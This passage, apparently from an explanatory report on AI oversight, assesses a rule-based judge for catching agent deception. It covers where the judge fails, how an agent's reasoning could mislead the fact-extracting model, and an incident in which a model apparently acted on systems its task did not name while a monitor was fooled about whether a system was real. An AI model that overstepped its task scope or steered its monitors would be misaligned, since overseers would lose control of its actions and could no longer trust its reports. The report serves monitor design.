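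The rules helped much less when the requirements were harder to reduce to a few facts. On tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, they raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the same agent from 59% to 64%, compared with a rise from 63% to 94% on deception. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks the requirements down wrongly or extracts a wrong fact, and the solver can't correct either mistake.

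They also describe the method as immune to persuasion, because the solver doesn't use the agent's explanations. But for some questions, the model that supplies the facts is given the full record, including the agent's intermediate reasoning, and could be misled by it before the solver receives anything.

The choice of questions would therefore have mattered a great deal in the Mythos 5 incident. If one had been "Is this system real?", the judge would have faced the question that the Opus 4.8 monitor got wrong, and the solver would have reasoned correctly from a false answer. "Did the model act on a system that the task didn't name?" is a better question for a weak judge, because the judge can compare the tool calls with the list of systems the task named and ignore what the model said it believed.

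That requires a list of the systems in scope, and none of the prompts in the four incidents included one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to state which systems are in scope in every prompt and to give the monitor the same limits. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording is an instruction that still applies if the internet turns out to be open, so a monitor can still enforce it.
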